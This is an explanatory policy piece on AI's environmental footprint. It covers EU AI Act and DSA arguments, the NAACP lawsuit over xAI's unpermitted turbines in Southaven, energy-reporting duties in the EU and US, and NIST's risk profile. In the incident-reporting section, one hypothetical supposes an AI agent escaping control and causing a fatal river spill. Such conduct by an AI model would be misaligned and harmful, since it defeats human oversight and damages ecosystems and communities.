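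Reasoning models are their best example. These models solve harder problems partly by doing more computing, so the added capability requires more electricity. But the emissions would be the same if the extra computing produced a wrong answer.

The Act also requires a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues reject a purely commercial reading of this phrase, because the EU's market rules also protect health and fundamental rights. In case the commercial reading does apply, they cite work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on the economic effects of environmental damage.

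But the effects of climate change do not show that any one model has a significant impact. Based on figures OpenAI gave in 2025, a year of ChatGPT prompts would use about 0.31 TWh of electricity. On a grid that emits 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, this would cause about 107,000 tonnes of emissions, or roughly 0.004% of the EU's annual total. Including training, video and long agent tasks would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot, but a court could still ask whether any single model's share was significant.

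A further condition is that the risk can spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on a model. Hacker and colleagues do not apply this condition to environmental harm. Each new product built on a model adds to the model's electricity use, but the emissions do not pass from one product to the next as a security flaw or a bias can.

Hacker and colleagues have a stronger case under the DSA. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. The DSA does not list the environment separately, but they argue that climate change and pollution threaten all of these interests. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA has no conditions about advanced capabilities or the Union market to complicate this argument.

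However, the DSA covers fewer AI services. A chatbot comes under these duties only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine, or is part of one. Hacker and colleagues also cite Kaesling and Wolf, who use sustainability to show how hard it is to tell a systemic risk from a local one.

Hacker and colleagues also propose four criteria of their own: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it is irreversible, and whether it spreads through complex connections. They conclude that environmental harm meets these criteria, partly because a hotter climate increases demand for cooling and therefore for energy. Emissions from cars and aircraft largely meet them too, so the criteria are better evidence that climate damage is systemic than that it is an AI risk.

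These are scholars' interpretations rather than court rulings. Hacker and colleagues also recommend that risk assessments under both laws explicitly cover climate effects and that the EU drop the market condition. Both changes would be less necessary if the current text clearly covered the environmental footprint.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, beside the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. It powered the site with gas turbines. By August 2024 it had 16 there without air permits, and by the end of March 2025 it had 35, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the American civil rights organisation. Residents protested at public meetings and in hundreds of letters. *Primary documents*, an online collection of records on the dispute, dates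 the county health department's permit for 15 turbines to 2 July 2025.

Later that month, xAI contacted Mississippi's environmental regulator about a second gas plant, just across the state line in Southaven, to supply its Colossus 2 data centre. The company said it could install turbines there without permits. Four days later the regulator agreed, on the grounds that each turbine would stay on a trailer, which made it "mobile", and would leave within 12 months. Between August and December, xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts.

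The NAACP estimates that these turbines could emit about 1,700 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Nine schools are within three miles. Nitrogen oxides contribute to ozone, and the NAACP says local ozone levels were already above the federal standard.

A federal permit for a plant this large would have required xAI to model the plant's effect on air quality, fit the best available pollution controls and let the public comment. The NAACP says xAI fitted catalytic equipment, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, to only 14 of the turbines. It estimates that the best controls could cut these emissions from the other 13 by 90% or more.

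The regulator later gave MZX Tech a permit for a different plant on the same site, with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1,200 megawatts. The permit limits nitrogen oxides to 423 tons a year. Per megawatt, the NAACP's estimate for the unpermitted turbines is almost ten times this limit. This compares an opponent's estimate with a legal maximum, but it suggests how much the choice of equipment affects emissions for the same amount of electricity.

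Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a press release from one of the groups representing the NAACP, says the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed in January 2026 that large turbines like these need permits. The NAACP warned xAI in February and sued in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce its rules in court. In May it asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is over 100 feet (30 metres) long.

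Meanwhile, xAI kept adding turbines. By mid-May, the NAACP had counted 57 without permits, according to the news report *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a year, about three times the original estimate.

In June the U.S. Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side. It argues in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the suit threatens the power supply for AI that supports military operations, and that the executive branch has the final say on enforcing federal law. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the head of the EPA backed the motion in July.

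On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's claim that it could end the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI on its own authority, though she let it take part in the case (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The government then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it does have this power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

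On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the Mississippi regulator's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In late November, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* gave that ruling as the latest development, and the NAACP was still asking the court to stop the turbines.

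The case could affect other industries too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that nearly every major federal environmental law allows such suits. A win for the NAACP would confirm that private groups can sometimes enforce the law even after a state regulator has approved a project and the EPA has declined to act.

### Would an AI risk framework have changed anything?

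A typical frontier safety framework would have made no difference in Southaven. xAI's own 2025 framework focused on malicious use and loss of control, and testing the company's chatbot, Grok, would not have revealed a missing air permit.

The EU's code of practice would probably not have helped either. xAI signed its Safety and Security chapter, which lists the environment among the subjects to consider. The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, the month the first turbines arrived in Southaven, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Even then, smog in Mississippi has no obvious effect on the EU market. The reading proposed by Hacker and colleagues might cover the turbines' carbon dioxide, but it would do little to protect people from the other pollutants.

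A broader framework might have required xAI to assess the plant before building it. But xAI had already asked the state about permits and received the answer it wanted, so an internal assessor could have recorded that the turbines were exempt. The framework would have changed the outcome only if it had set a stricter standard than the regulator's, such as catalytic controls on every turbine, or required a reviewer whom xAI could not overrule. An independent reviewer might well have noticed that federal rules can treat a turbine as stationary even when it is mounted on a vehicle.

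The Clean Air Act already required the assessment, controls and public comment that a good framework would have added. The main failure was in enforcement. The state granted an exemption that a judge later rejected, and the federal government tried to end the suit. The maximum penalty of $124,426 a day for each violation comes to about $45 million a year, which is small compared with the billions a large data centre costs. An order to shut down the turbines would be a much stronger deterrent.

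The case is still relevant to AI risk because the competitive pressure that worries safety researchers can also weaken environmental enforcement. The Justice Department cited AI's military value as a reason to stop the suit, and xAI boasted of how quickly it had built its data centres.

### Four ways to handle it

People who say that environmental harm should or should not "count" as an AI risk may have different policies in mind. The table lists four such policies, with a judgement of how each might have worked in Southaven.

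| Position | What it would require | Likely effect in Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| Full category | A threshold for environmental harm, with safeguards or a halt when a developer reaches it | Could have stopped the plant, if the threshold covered local air pollution |
| Cost weighed in decisions | A comparison of environmental costs and expected benefits before the developer goes ahead | Could have led to cleaner turbines, if the review came before construction |
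| Disclosure only | Published figures on resources and pollution | Could have alerted residents sooner, without stopping the turbines |
| Environmental law alone | Compliance with the same permits and prices as other industries | What happened, with slow and disputed enforcement |

Treating AI's environmental footprint as a full risk category would give it the same standing as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Hacker and colleagues come close to this position in EU law. However, a suitable threshold is hard to set. A limit on carbon dioxide would not cover harm to a town's air or water, and a limit on each model would miss the combined footprint of a company that runs dozens of small ones. A company-wide limit would avoid that last problem, but the framework would then be regulating an industrial business rather than a model.

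Schön and colleagues want developers to assess environmental and social harms before releasing a model, deploying it at scale or expanding major infrastructure. They also want those harms weighed against the benefits to society and the results independently verified.

An environmental review at the time of a model's release comes too late to prevent most of the emissions from training, although the developer can still limit everyday use. Gas turbines may start running long before the release decision. A review before construction could deal with the site, power source and pollution controls while the developer can still change them cheaply. It would also let the safety team concentrate on the model. However, a developer that does the review alone has an obvious incentive to overstate the benefits.

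Disclosure is less demanding and doesn't require agreement on a threshold. In Southaven, the NAACP had to work out the number of turbines from emails, satellite images and thermal photographs, so published figures would have saved time. But publicity did not stop xAI, which was still adding turbines in May 2026 even though they were the subject of a federal lawsuit.

Relying on environmental law alone treats AI developers like any other polluter. This is the simplest position, and it suits carbon dioxide well where emissions are properly priced or capped. It also gives outsiders rights that a company's voluntary policy does not, including the right to sue. But its success depends on regulators acting in time. More than a year after the first turbines arrived in Southaven, the court had still not decided whether xAI needed permits to run them.

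## What must AI developers and data-centre operators report by law?

In the European Union, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must record how much energy the models use, but only regulators can ask to see the figure. Large data centres in the EU must report their energy and water use every year, and New Jersey passed a similar law in August 2026. The United States has no such requirement at the federal level, although members of Congress have introduced several bills.

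These laws cover AI models and data centres separately. A data centre's report doesn't show which models used the electricity, and a model's documentation can leave out most of the electricity used to run it.

### The energy entry in the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The duty applies wherever the model was trained, so it also covers American and Chinese developers that offer models in the EU.

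The provider hands over this documentation only if asked by a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Officials must keep the information confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a different document. Annex XII requires it to state the number of parameters but not energy use, so a hospital choosing between two models could not rely on it to compare how much electricity they use.

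The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose the same fine for incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information.

The Act exempts providers of free, open-source models from this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. It also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company does not have to document the energy used to train a large model that it then abandons.

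Energy also appears in Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission considers when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk. One item is the amount of computation used for training, which the Commission may estimate from the training run's energy consumption. High energy use counts here as a sign of a capable model, not as a harm.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation meant to simplify the rules. The amendments kept the energy entry and the rule that lets a provider estimate the figure from computing resources, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

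### What developers write on the form

Providers can meet the duty by filling in a form from the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They enter the training energy in megawatt-hours (MWh), to at least two significant figures, and describe how they measured or estimated it. The earlier hypothetical training run on 100 racks of chips would appear as 2.6 × 10⁴ MWh.

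The form does not specify which energy use to count. The figure of 2.6 × 10⁴ MWh includes cooling and other overheads. A developer that counted only the electricity reaching the racks would enter 2.4 × 10⁴ MWh, and one that counted only the accelerators would enter even less. Developers can also differ on whether to include failed runs and early experiments. An official could see these differences by reading the description of each method, but could not easily correct for them.

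A developer may enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate the energy because a computing or hardware supplier has not provided critical information, but it must state what kind of information is missing. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that this exemption violates the AI Act and urged the Commission to fix it when assessing the code. The Commission approved the code unchanged a few days later.

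Lagodinsky has a good legal point. The Act lets a provider estimate energy use from the computing resources used, and a developer almost always knows roughly how much computing it paid for. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that owns its data centres, such as Google, would also struggle to justify an "N/A".

The practical damage is smaller for the AI Office than for everyone else, because the form also asks for the number of days that each type of chip ran. The form's own example is 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 days on the newer H100. At their maximum rated power of 0.4 and 0.7 kilowatts, those chips would use:

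1. 400,000 × 24 hours × 0.4 kW = 3.84 million kWh
2. 200,000 × 24 hours × 0.7 kW = 3.36 million kWh.

The total is 7,200 MWh for the accelerators alone. Officials could add an allowance for processors, memory and cooling to get a usable estimate, even if the developer had written "N/A". National authorities would find this harder, because they receive the training time and the amount of computation only as broad ranges.

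A bigger omission is the energy consumed by everyday use. For inference, the form instead covers the computation needed to complete a test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. According to a footnote, this is because the energy depends on more than the model itself.

Suppose a developer reports 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for 100,000 tokens, the form's example figure. An A100 running at full speed would take about 27 minutes to perform them. At 0.4 kilowatts, it would use 0.18 kWh, or 0.7 Wh for a 400-token answer. If the chip ran at a third of its full speed while drawing the same power, the answer would take 2.2 Wh, but the reported number of operations would be the same.

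The form also omits the number of prompts a model answers. If the model from the hypothetical training run answered a trillion prompts at 0.24 Wh each, answering them would take 240,000 MWh, and the 26,400 MWh entered for training would be about a tenth of the total. A developer that runs its own chatbot could measure the energy used to answer prompts, as Google did for Gemini, but the developer of an open model usually could not, because other people run copies on their own machines.

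### Measurement standards that don't exist yet

Article 53 lets the Commission adopt rules on how to calculate energy use, to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". Until it adopts them, developers using the code's form are instructed to describe their own methods.

Technical standards could also fill the gap. Article 40 requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for documents on reducing high-risk AI systems' use of energy and other resources, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. "High-risk" is the Act's term for systems used in sensitive areas, such as medical devices, hiring and critical infrastructure. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the standards bodies have not yet delivered these documents, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined.

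The July amendments may have removed the Commission's explicit duty to request energy standards. They replaced wording in the second paragraph of Article 40, but Osborne Clarke notes that it is unclear whether the new text replaces the whole paragraph or only its first part. The duty is in a later part, so it would be lost only if the whole paragraph was replaced. Even then, work under an existing request could continue.

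The Commission has paid for a study of how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission asked developers, users and suppliers what data they can obtain on computing, electricity and hardware, for both training and everyday use. The results may inform a measurement framework for the AI Act and possibly an energy label for AI. However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis in the Act for such a label, so it would probably need new legislation to make one compulsory.

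The Commission could build on existing work. An overview by the G7 French Presidency (2026) lists a method from two telecommunications standards bodies, the ITU and ETSI, that covers the full life cycle of AI systems, including raw materials. It also lists a project by the engineering association IEEE to standardise reporting on energy, water, carbon emissions and materials. Arcep (2025), the French communications regulator, also supports a common framework. The difficulty is choosing one method and making companies use it.

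### When an AI system damages the environment

The AI Act also requires reporting of environmental harm caused by AI behaviour. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to results such as "serious harm to property or the environment". Ordinary electricity use is neither an incident nor a malfunction, so the definition does not cover AI's environmental footprint.

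The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. If an AI agent escaped control and caused a spill that killed every fish in a remote river, the serious harm to the river would be enough to meet the definition. California's SB 53 would probably not cover such a spill.

The reporting rules for a serious incident, such as a spill, depend on the type of AI involved. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Providers of high-risk systems must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, as soon as they establish a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They have at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if somebody died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of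 critical infrastructure.

After reporting, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate the cause, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission, but these rules don't require anyone to inform the public.

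Under the amendments, these reports generally go to the AI Office instead of a national authority if the same company built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office's exclusive powers over such systems start on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The amendments also postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as the most consequential change. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The separate duty for models with systemic risk already applies.

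The duty can be narrow. The agent that opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant might count as high-risk if it is a safety component of regulated machinery, but might not if it is a general assistant that the plant's staff had connected to the controls. The plant's operator would still have to report a major accident under EU industrial safety law, but that report would cover the chemical and the damage, and not necessarily the fault in the AI.

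### Reports from European data centres

The main EU law for data-centre buildings is the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which covers those whose installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts of power. Four racks of the Nvidia Blackwell chips described earlier would exceed that, so the directive should cover nearly every site in the EU that trains large models.

Operators must report each year to a European database. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry association, gives the first deadline as 15 September 2024, for data on 2023. Since 2025, the deadline has been 15 May, for data on the previous calendar year. Some countries collect the reports through a national platform and send them to the database.

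The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved* lists the main items:

- floor area, installed power and the volume of data
- energy consumption and PUE
- temperature settings and the use of waste heat
- water use
- the use of renewable energy.

These figures would let a regulator compare the efficiency of two buildings, but no item separates AI from web hosting or file storage.

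The public sees less data than regulators do. According to the European Commission's draft rules (2026), Article 12 of the directive requires member states to make data centres publish information on their own energy performance and sustainability, while the European database presents the data in aggregated form. A resident who wants figures for one site therefore has to rely on its operator, which can withhold trade secrets.

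The publication duty also depends on national law, because a directive requires governments to make rules, whereas the delegated regulation on the database binds operators directly. In Ireland, where data centres use a large share of the electricity, the government's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* describes Article 12 as still "in the process of being transposed", although operators must already report to the database.

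Germany introduced its rules earlier. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Act set a 300-kilowatt threshold, lower than the EU's. CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, a law firm's guide, describes a German national database. Penalties for not reporting vary because each member state sets its own.

Japan also requires companies that use a large amount of energy to report to the government every year. Since 2022, its economy ministry has set data-centre companies a benchmark PUE of 1.4. Like the European scheme, the benchmark concerns the efficiency of buildings, so an operator can meet it while its total electricity use grows rapidly.

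### Energy labels and minimum standards

The EU plans to use the reported data to rate each data centre, under a proposal dated 21 September (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). The ratings are meant to let people compare the energy and water use of data centres in the same region, and to encourage operators to use cleaner electricity and share their waste heat.

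The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the scheme would cover sites above 500 kilowatts. It would also consider whether a site generates its own clean electricity and whether it can use less power when the grid is under strain. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to object. The first labels are due in 2027, with a review by the end of 2028.

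The ratings would run from A to G, like those on refrigerators. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) argues that green certificates weaken the scheme. A certificate lets a buyer claim renewable electricity that somebody else generated, possibly far away and at another time of day. If certificates improve the rating, an operator could get a better label without changing the power stations that supply its data centre. Google's market-based carbon figures have a similar problem.

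A label also rewards efficiency rather than lower total consumption. A very large data centre with excellent cooling could earn a better grade than a small one with old equipment and still use a hundred times as much electricity. The grade is useful to a company choosing where to rent servers, but a town that has to supply the power and water needs the totals.

The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards, which could bar the least efficient data centres rather than just rate them poorly. Its consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and it plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the Commission may publish its proposal before the study ends.

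### New Jersey and California

New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a reporting law on 27 August 2026. Data-centre operators must report to the state's Board of Public Utilities every six months. In *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use* (Nieto-Munoz, 2026), the required information includes:

- total energy consumption
- the energy used for cooling and for computing equipment
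- peak daily water use and the sources of the water
- backup power supplies.

This list is well chosen for local planning. The regulator can use the energy figures to estimate how much electricity goes to overheads. Utilities need the peak daily water use to plan their pipes, and information on backup power can alert officials to generators that may pollute the air. However, the list omits emissions and the amount of computing done for AI.

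The Board will publish a summary, but the law limits what people can obtain through public-records requests. Ben Dziobek, the director of the Climate Revolution Action Network, objected that nobody will independently check what companies report. Other campaigners wanted the state to stop all data-centre construction, arguing that reports on energy and water come too late if the damage has already happened.

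Twice-yearly reports can still help with later decisions, such as whether to approve an extension or a second site nearby. They are less useful for a first project, when the town needs a forecast. California's two new laws, AB 2619 and AB 2469, are meant to cover both situations. According to Kiparsky, they require data-centre developers to give the state more information about their potential and actual water use. If officials can compare forecasts with actual use, they can also judge how much to trust later forecasts.

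Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 93, in 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements on the industry before understanding the effect on businesses and customers. The laws he signed in 2026 deal with water, so they do not fill the gap in information about electricity. Another California law, SB 253 of 2023, concerns the greenhouse gas emissions of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It covers the whole company, so it would not isolate AI's emissions either. Business groups have challenged it in court.

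### Bills in Congress

The most direct federal proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced it in the House on 8 June, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes what the bill would require.

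Operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts would have to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the "full range of environmental impacts". The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. The threshold, 100 times the EU's, would exclude many smaller data centres, but not the huge sites that developers build to train their leading models.

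If an operator failed to report, the EPA would first ask it to correct the problem. After six months, the agency could impose a penalty based on the site's size and the length of the delay. The bill doesn't specify a dollar amount for the penalty and provides no extra money for the work. It would also order a one-year study of AI's environmental impacts, and a group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop measurement standards.

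A 2024 version of the bill would only have created a voluntary reporting system. Compulsory reporting would matter in cases like Southaven, where xAI had no reason to disclose information about its turbines voluntarily. But the EPA would have to enforce the requirement, and its head supported the government's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit over those turbines. An agency with little interest in enforcement could choose not to impose the penalty.

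The Data Center Oversight Act would give the job to the Energy Information Administration, the statistics agency of the Department of Energy. Representative Eugene Vindman introduced it at the end of October. According to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026), the agency would publish information on both existing and proposed data centres, including:

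- who owns them
- how much energy and water they use
- what costs they may pass on to other utility customers
- whether the owners have signed secrecy agreements with public officials
- whether the site is within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of a school, home, hospital or national park.

Companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. That is about eight times the maximum daily penalty for each violation in the Southaven case. Over a year, the fines could reach $365 million, which even a large developer would find hard to ignore. The question about secrecy agreements is also unusual, and the answers would help residents who cannot find out who plans to build near them.

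*Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint* (Jones, 2026) lists two more bills. One would require data centres of at least 25 megawatts to report monthly water figures and five-year projections. The other, the Data Center Transparency Act, would cover electricity, pollutants discharged into water and effects on air quality. The air quality information would have been the most relevant to people living near xAI's turbines.

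None of these bills has become law. Both versions of the AI Environmental Impacts Act were still pending in late November, and Vindman's bill was barely a month old. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Democrats will then control the House, which improves the chances of a vote there.

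Congress has shown more interest in electricity costs. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The Senate voted 57 to 43 in favour, which was not enough to overcome opposition from Democrats. The bill would not by itself require environmental reporting.

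### Why the two sets of reports don't fit together

Suppose a data centre reports using 700,000 MWh in a year. That year it trained two models for one developer, ran a chatbot for another and stored records for a bank. Even if the AI Office had a form showing that one of the training runs used 26,400 MWh, it could not work out how the remaining electricity was divided among the other model, the chatbot and the bank's records.

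The reports also cover different places. The AI Act applies to a model sold in the EU even if its developer trained it in Memphis, but the Energy Efficiency Directive does not apply to the data centre there. A data centre in Finland must report its energy use even if it is training a model that will never be sold in Europe. The EU can therefore have a model's training energy without the data centre's water use, or the water use without the training energy.

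Data-centre reports and model documentation also cover different periods, so adding them up would not produce an annual total for AI. Data centres report for a calendar year, or for six months in New Jersey. A model's documentation covers a training run that may begin in one year and end in the next, and the developer updates the documentation when the model changes.

One way to connect the reports would be to record accelerator-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Operators know which customers rent which machines because they bill for them. A regulator could ask each large site how many accelerator-hours went to training, everyday use and other work, and divide the site's energy use in proportion. The division would be approximate, since chips do not always draw the same power, but much better than a single total for the building.

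Companies would object that these records reveal how they train their models. A regulator could reduce that concern by keeping the details confidential and publishing only national totals for training and use. The AI Office already receives chip-days for training through the code's form, so the main change would be extending this kind of record to everyday use and to data-centre reports.

### Independent measurement

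A reporting duty works only if someone can detect incorrect figures. The policy brief *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* points out that technology companies restrict access to data on individual AI systems and on AI's overall resource use. Researchers therefore have little to check a company's claims against.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026) proposes measurements that do not depend entirely on the companies. It recommends compulsory reports on electricity and water, air-quality and temperature monitors at the edge of each site, and an independent study of infrasound (noise too low for people to hear). The study would focus on data centres near homes and schools.

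Colorado could begin monitoring before its largest data centres open, which would give officials a baseline to compare with later readings. In June 2026 the state had 68 operating data centres. None of them uses 100 megawatts or more, but companies have proposed or are building five that would. Together, those five could use about as much electricity as 84% of the state's households.

Monitors at the site boundary are particularly useful for tracking local pollution. In Southaven, they could have measured nitrogen oxides near the turbines. The NAACP instead had to estimate emissions from the type and number of machines. A single monitor cannot distinguish turbine exhaust from traffic fumes, so officials would need monitors upwind and downwind, and records of when the turbines ran.

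Electricity and water use are easier to check. A utility's meters show how much a data centre buys, so a regulator can compare the bills with the company's report at little cost. The bills don't include electricity the operator generates or groundwater it pumps itself. For those, inspectors could use the gas supplier's records for on-site turbines and require a meter on each well.

An outside meter can't show how much energy a particular model uses. An auditor would have to see the developer's records of which machines ran the model and how much power they drew, or run standard tasks on the developer's equipment. Running a few tasks would let the auditor check the energy per answer, but calculating the total would also require the number of answers. European law already lets officials request documents and could eventually set a common method, but the current form doesn't require either figure.

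### The duties side by side

The table separates the duties on models from those on buildings, and laws from proposals.

| Measure | Who reports | What | Who sees it | Status and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Energy consumption, known or estimated | AI Office and national authorities, on request | In force; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
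| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk and of high-risk systems | Incidents that seriously harm the environment | AI Office or national authorities | In force for models with systemic risk; rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| **Buildings** | | | | |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres of at least 500 kW | Energy, water, waste heat and renewable energy | Authorities; the public sees aggregated data and what operators publish | In force; penalties set by each country |
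| EU rating scheme | Data centres above 500 kW | A–G label | Public | Proposed; first labels due in 2027 |
| Japan's energy-saving law | Large energy users, including data-centre companies | Energy use and efficiency | Government | In force |
| New Jersey, S3379 | Data-centre operators | Energy, peak water use and backup power, twice a year | Board of Public Utilities; public summary | Signed in August 2026 |
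| California, AB 2619 and AB 2469 | Data-centre developers | Potential and actual water use | State of California | Signed in 2026 |
| US AI Environmental Impacts Act | AI data centres above 50 MW | All environmental impacts, once a year | EPA; public, except for commercial secrets | Bill; penalty with no fixed amount |
| US Data Center Oversight Act | Data-centre operators | Ownership, energy, water and costs to utility customers | Energy Information Administration; public | Bill; fines of up to $1 million a day |

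## How can an organisation assess environmental harm alongside other AI risks?

An organisation can estimate the electricity and water each option would use and the emissions it would produce before choosing one, and name somebody who must act if the figures exceed a limit. Standards bodies have published guidance on what to estimate but leave each organisation to set its own limits. Tests of AI models instead assess whether a model would help somebody damage the environment.

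In the example below, a company with ten million queries a month would avoid roughly 2 to 17 tonnes of emissions a month by choosing a small model over a large one. But a slightly lower error rate could still justify the large model.

### NIST's profile for generative AI

The 2024 generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the US standards institute, lists environmental impacts among 12 risks, alongside chemical and biological weapons, false answers and harmful bias. NIST defines environmental impacts as those from "high compute resource utilization in training or operating" generative models, and related outcomes that may harm ecosystems.

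NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence, so a harm as well documented as electricity use easily qualifies. It left out speculative risks from future systems, whereas frontier safety frameworks concentrate on disasters that have not happened yet.

NIST says that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco, but this evidence is weak. The figure appears to come from a 2019 estimate by Strubell's team, which Google researchers later found to be many times too high. A company should not copy it into its own assessment.

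NIST suggests four actions under an item called MEASURE 2.12:

1. Assess the safety of physical environments when deploying a system.
2. Document the expected environmental impacts of developing, maintaining and deploying a model, as part of product design decisions.
3. Measure or estimate impacts such as energy and water use for training, fine-tuning and deployment, and check the trade-off between resources spent on training and on everyday use.
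4. Check that carbon capture or offset programmes work, and deal with concerns about greenwashing.

The first action is closer to environmental harm caused by an AI system's behaviour, such as an agent opening the wrong valve. NIST labels it as dangerous content, not environmental impact. The second action is well timed, because a design team can still change the model. The pre-release assessment that Schön and colleagues propose would often come later.

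The trade-off in the third action depends on how many people use the model. If a company spends 1,000 MWh training a smaller version of a model that saves 0.2 Wh per answer, it recovers the energy after five billion answers. A service with ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day would reach that number in two days, but one with ten million queries a month would need more than 41 years. The operator of the smaller service should look for a small model that somebody else has already trained.

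NIST also suggests talking directly to communities to find out which people and ecosystems a system might affect. It lists this under fairness and bias, so a sustainability team that reads only MEASURE 2.12 would miss it.

The profile's definition covers training and operation but does not mention mining or discarded hardware. The reference site myctrl.tools gives broader guidance for the same item in NIST's parent framework, including raw materials, transport, electronic waste and rebound effects. A company that wants to assess the whole footprint should start from that longer list.

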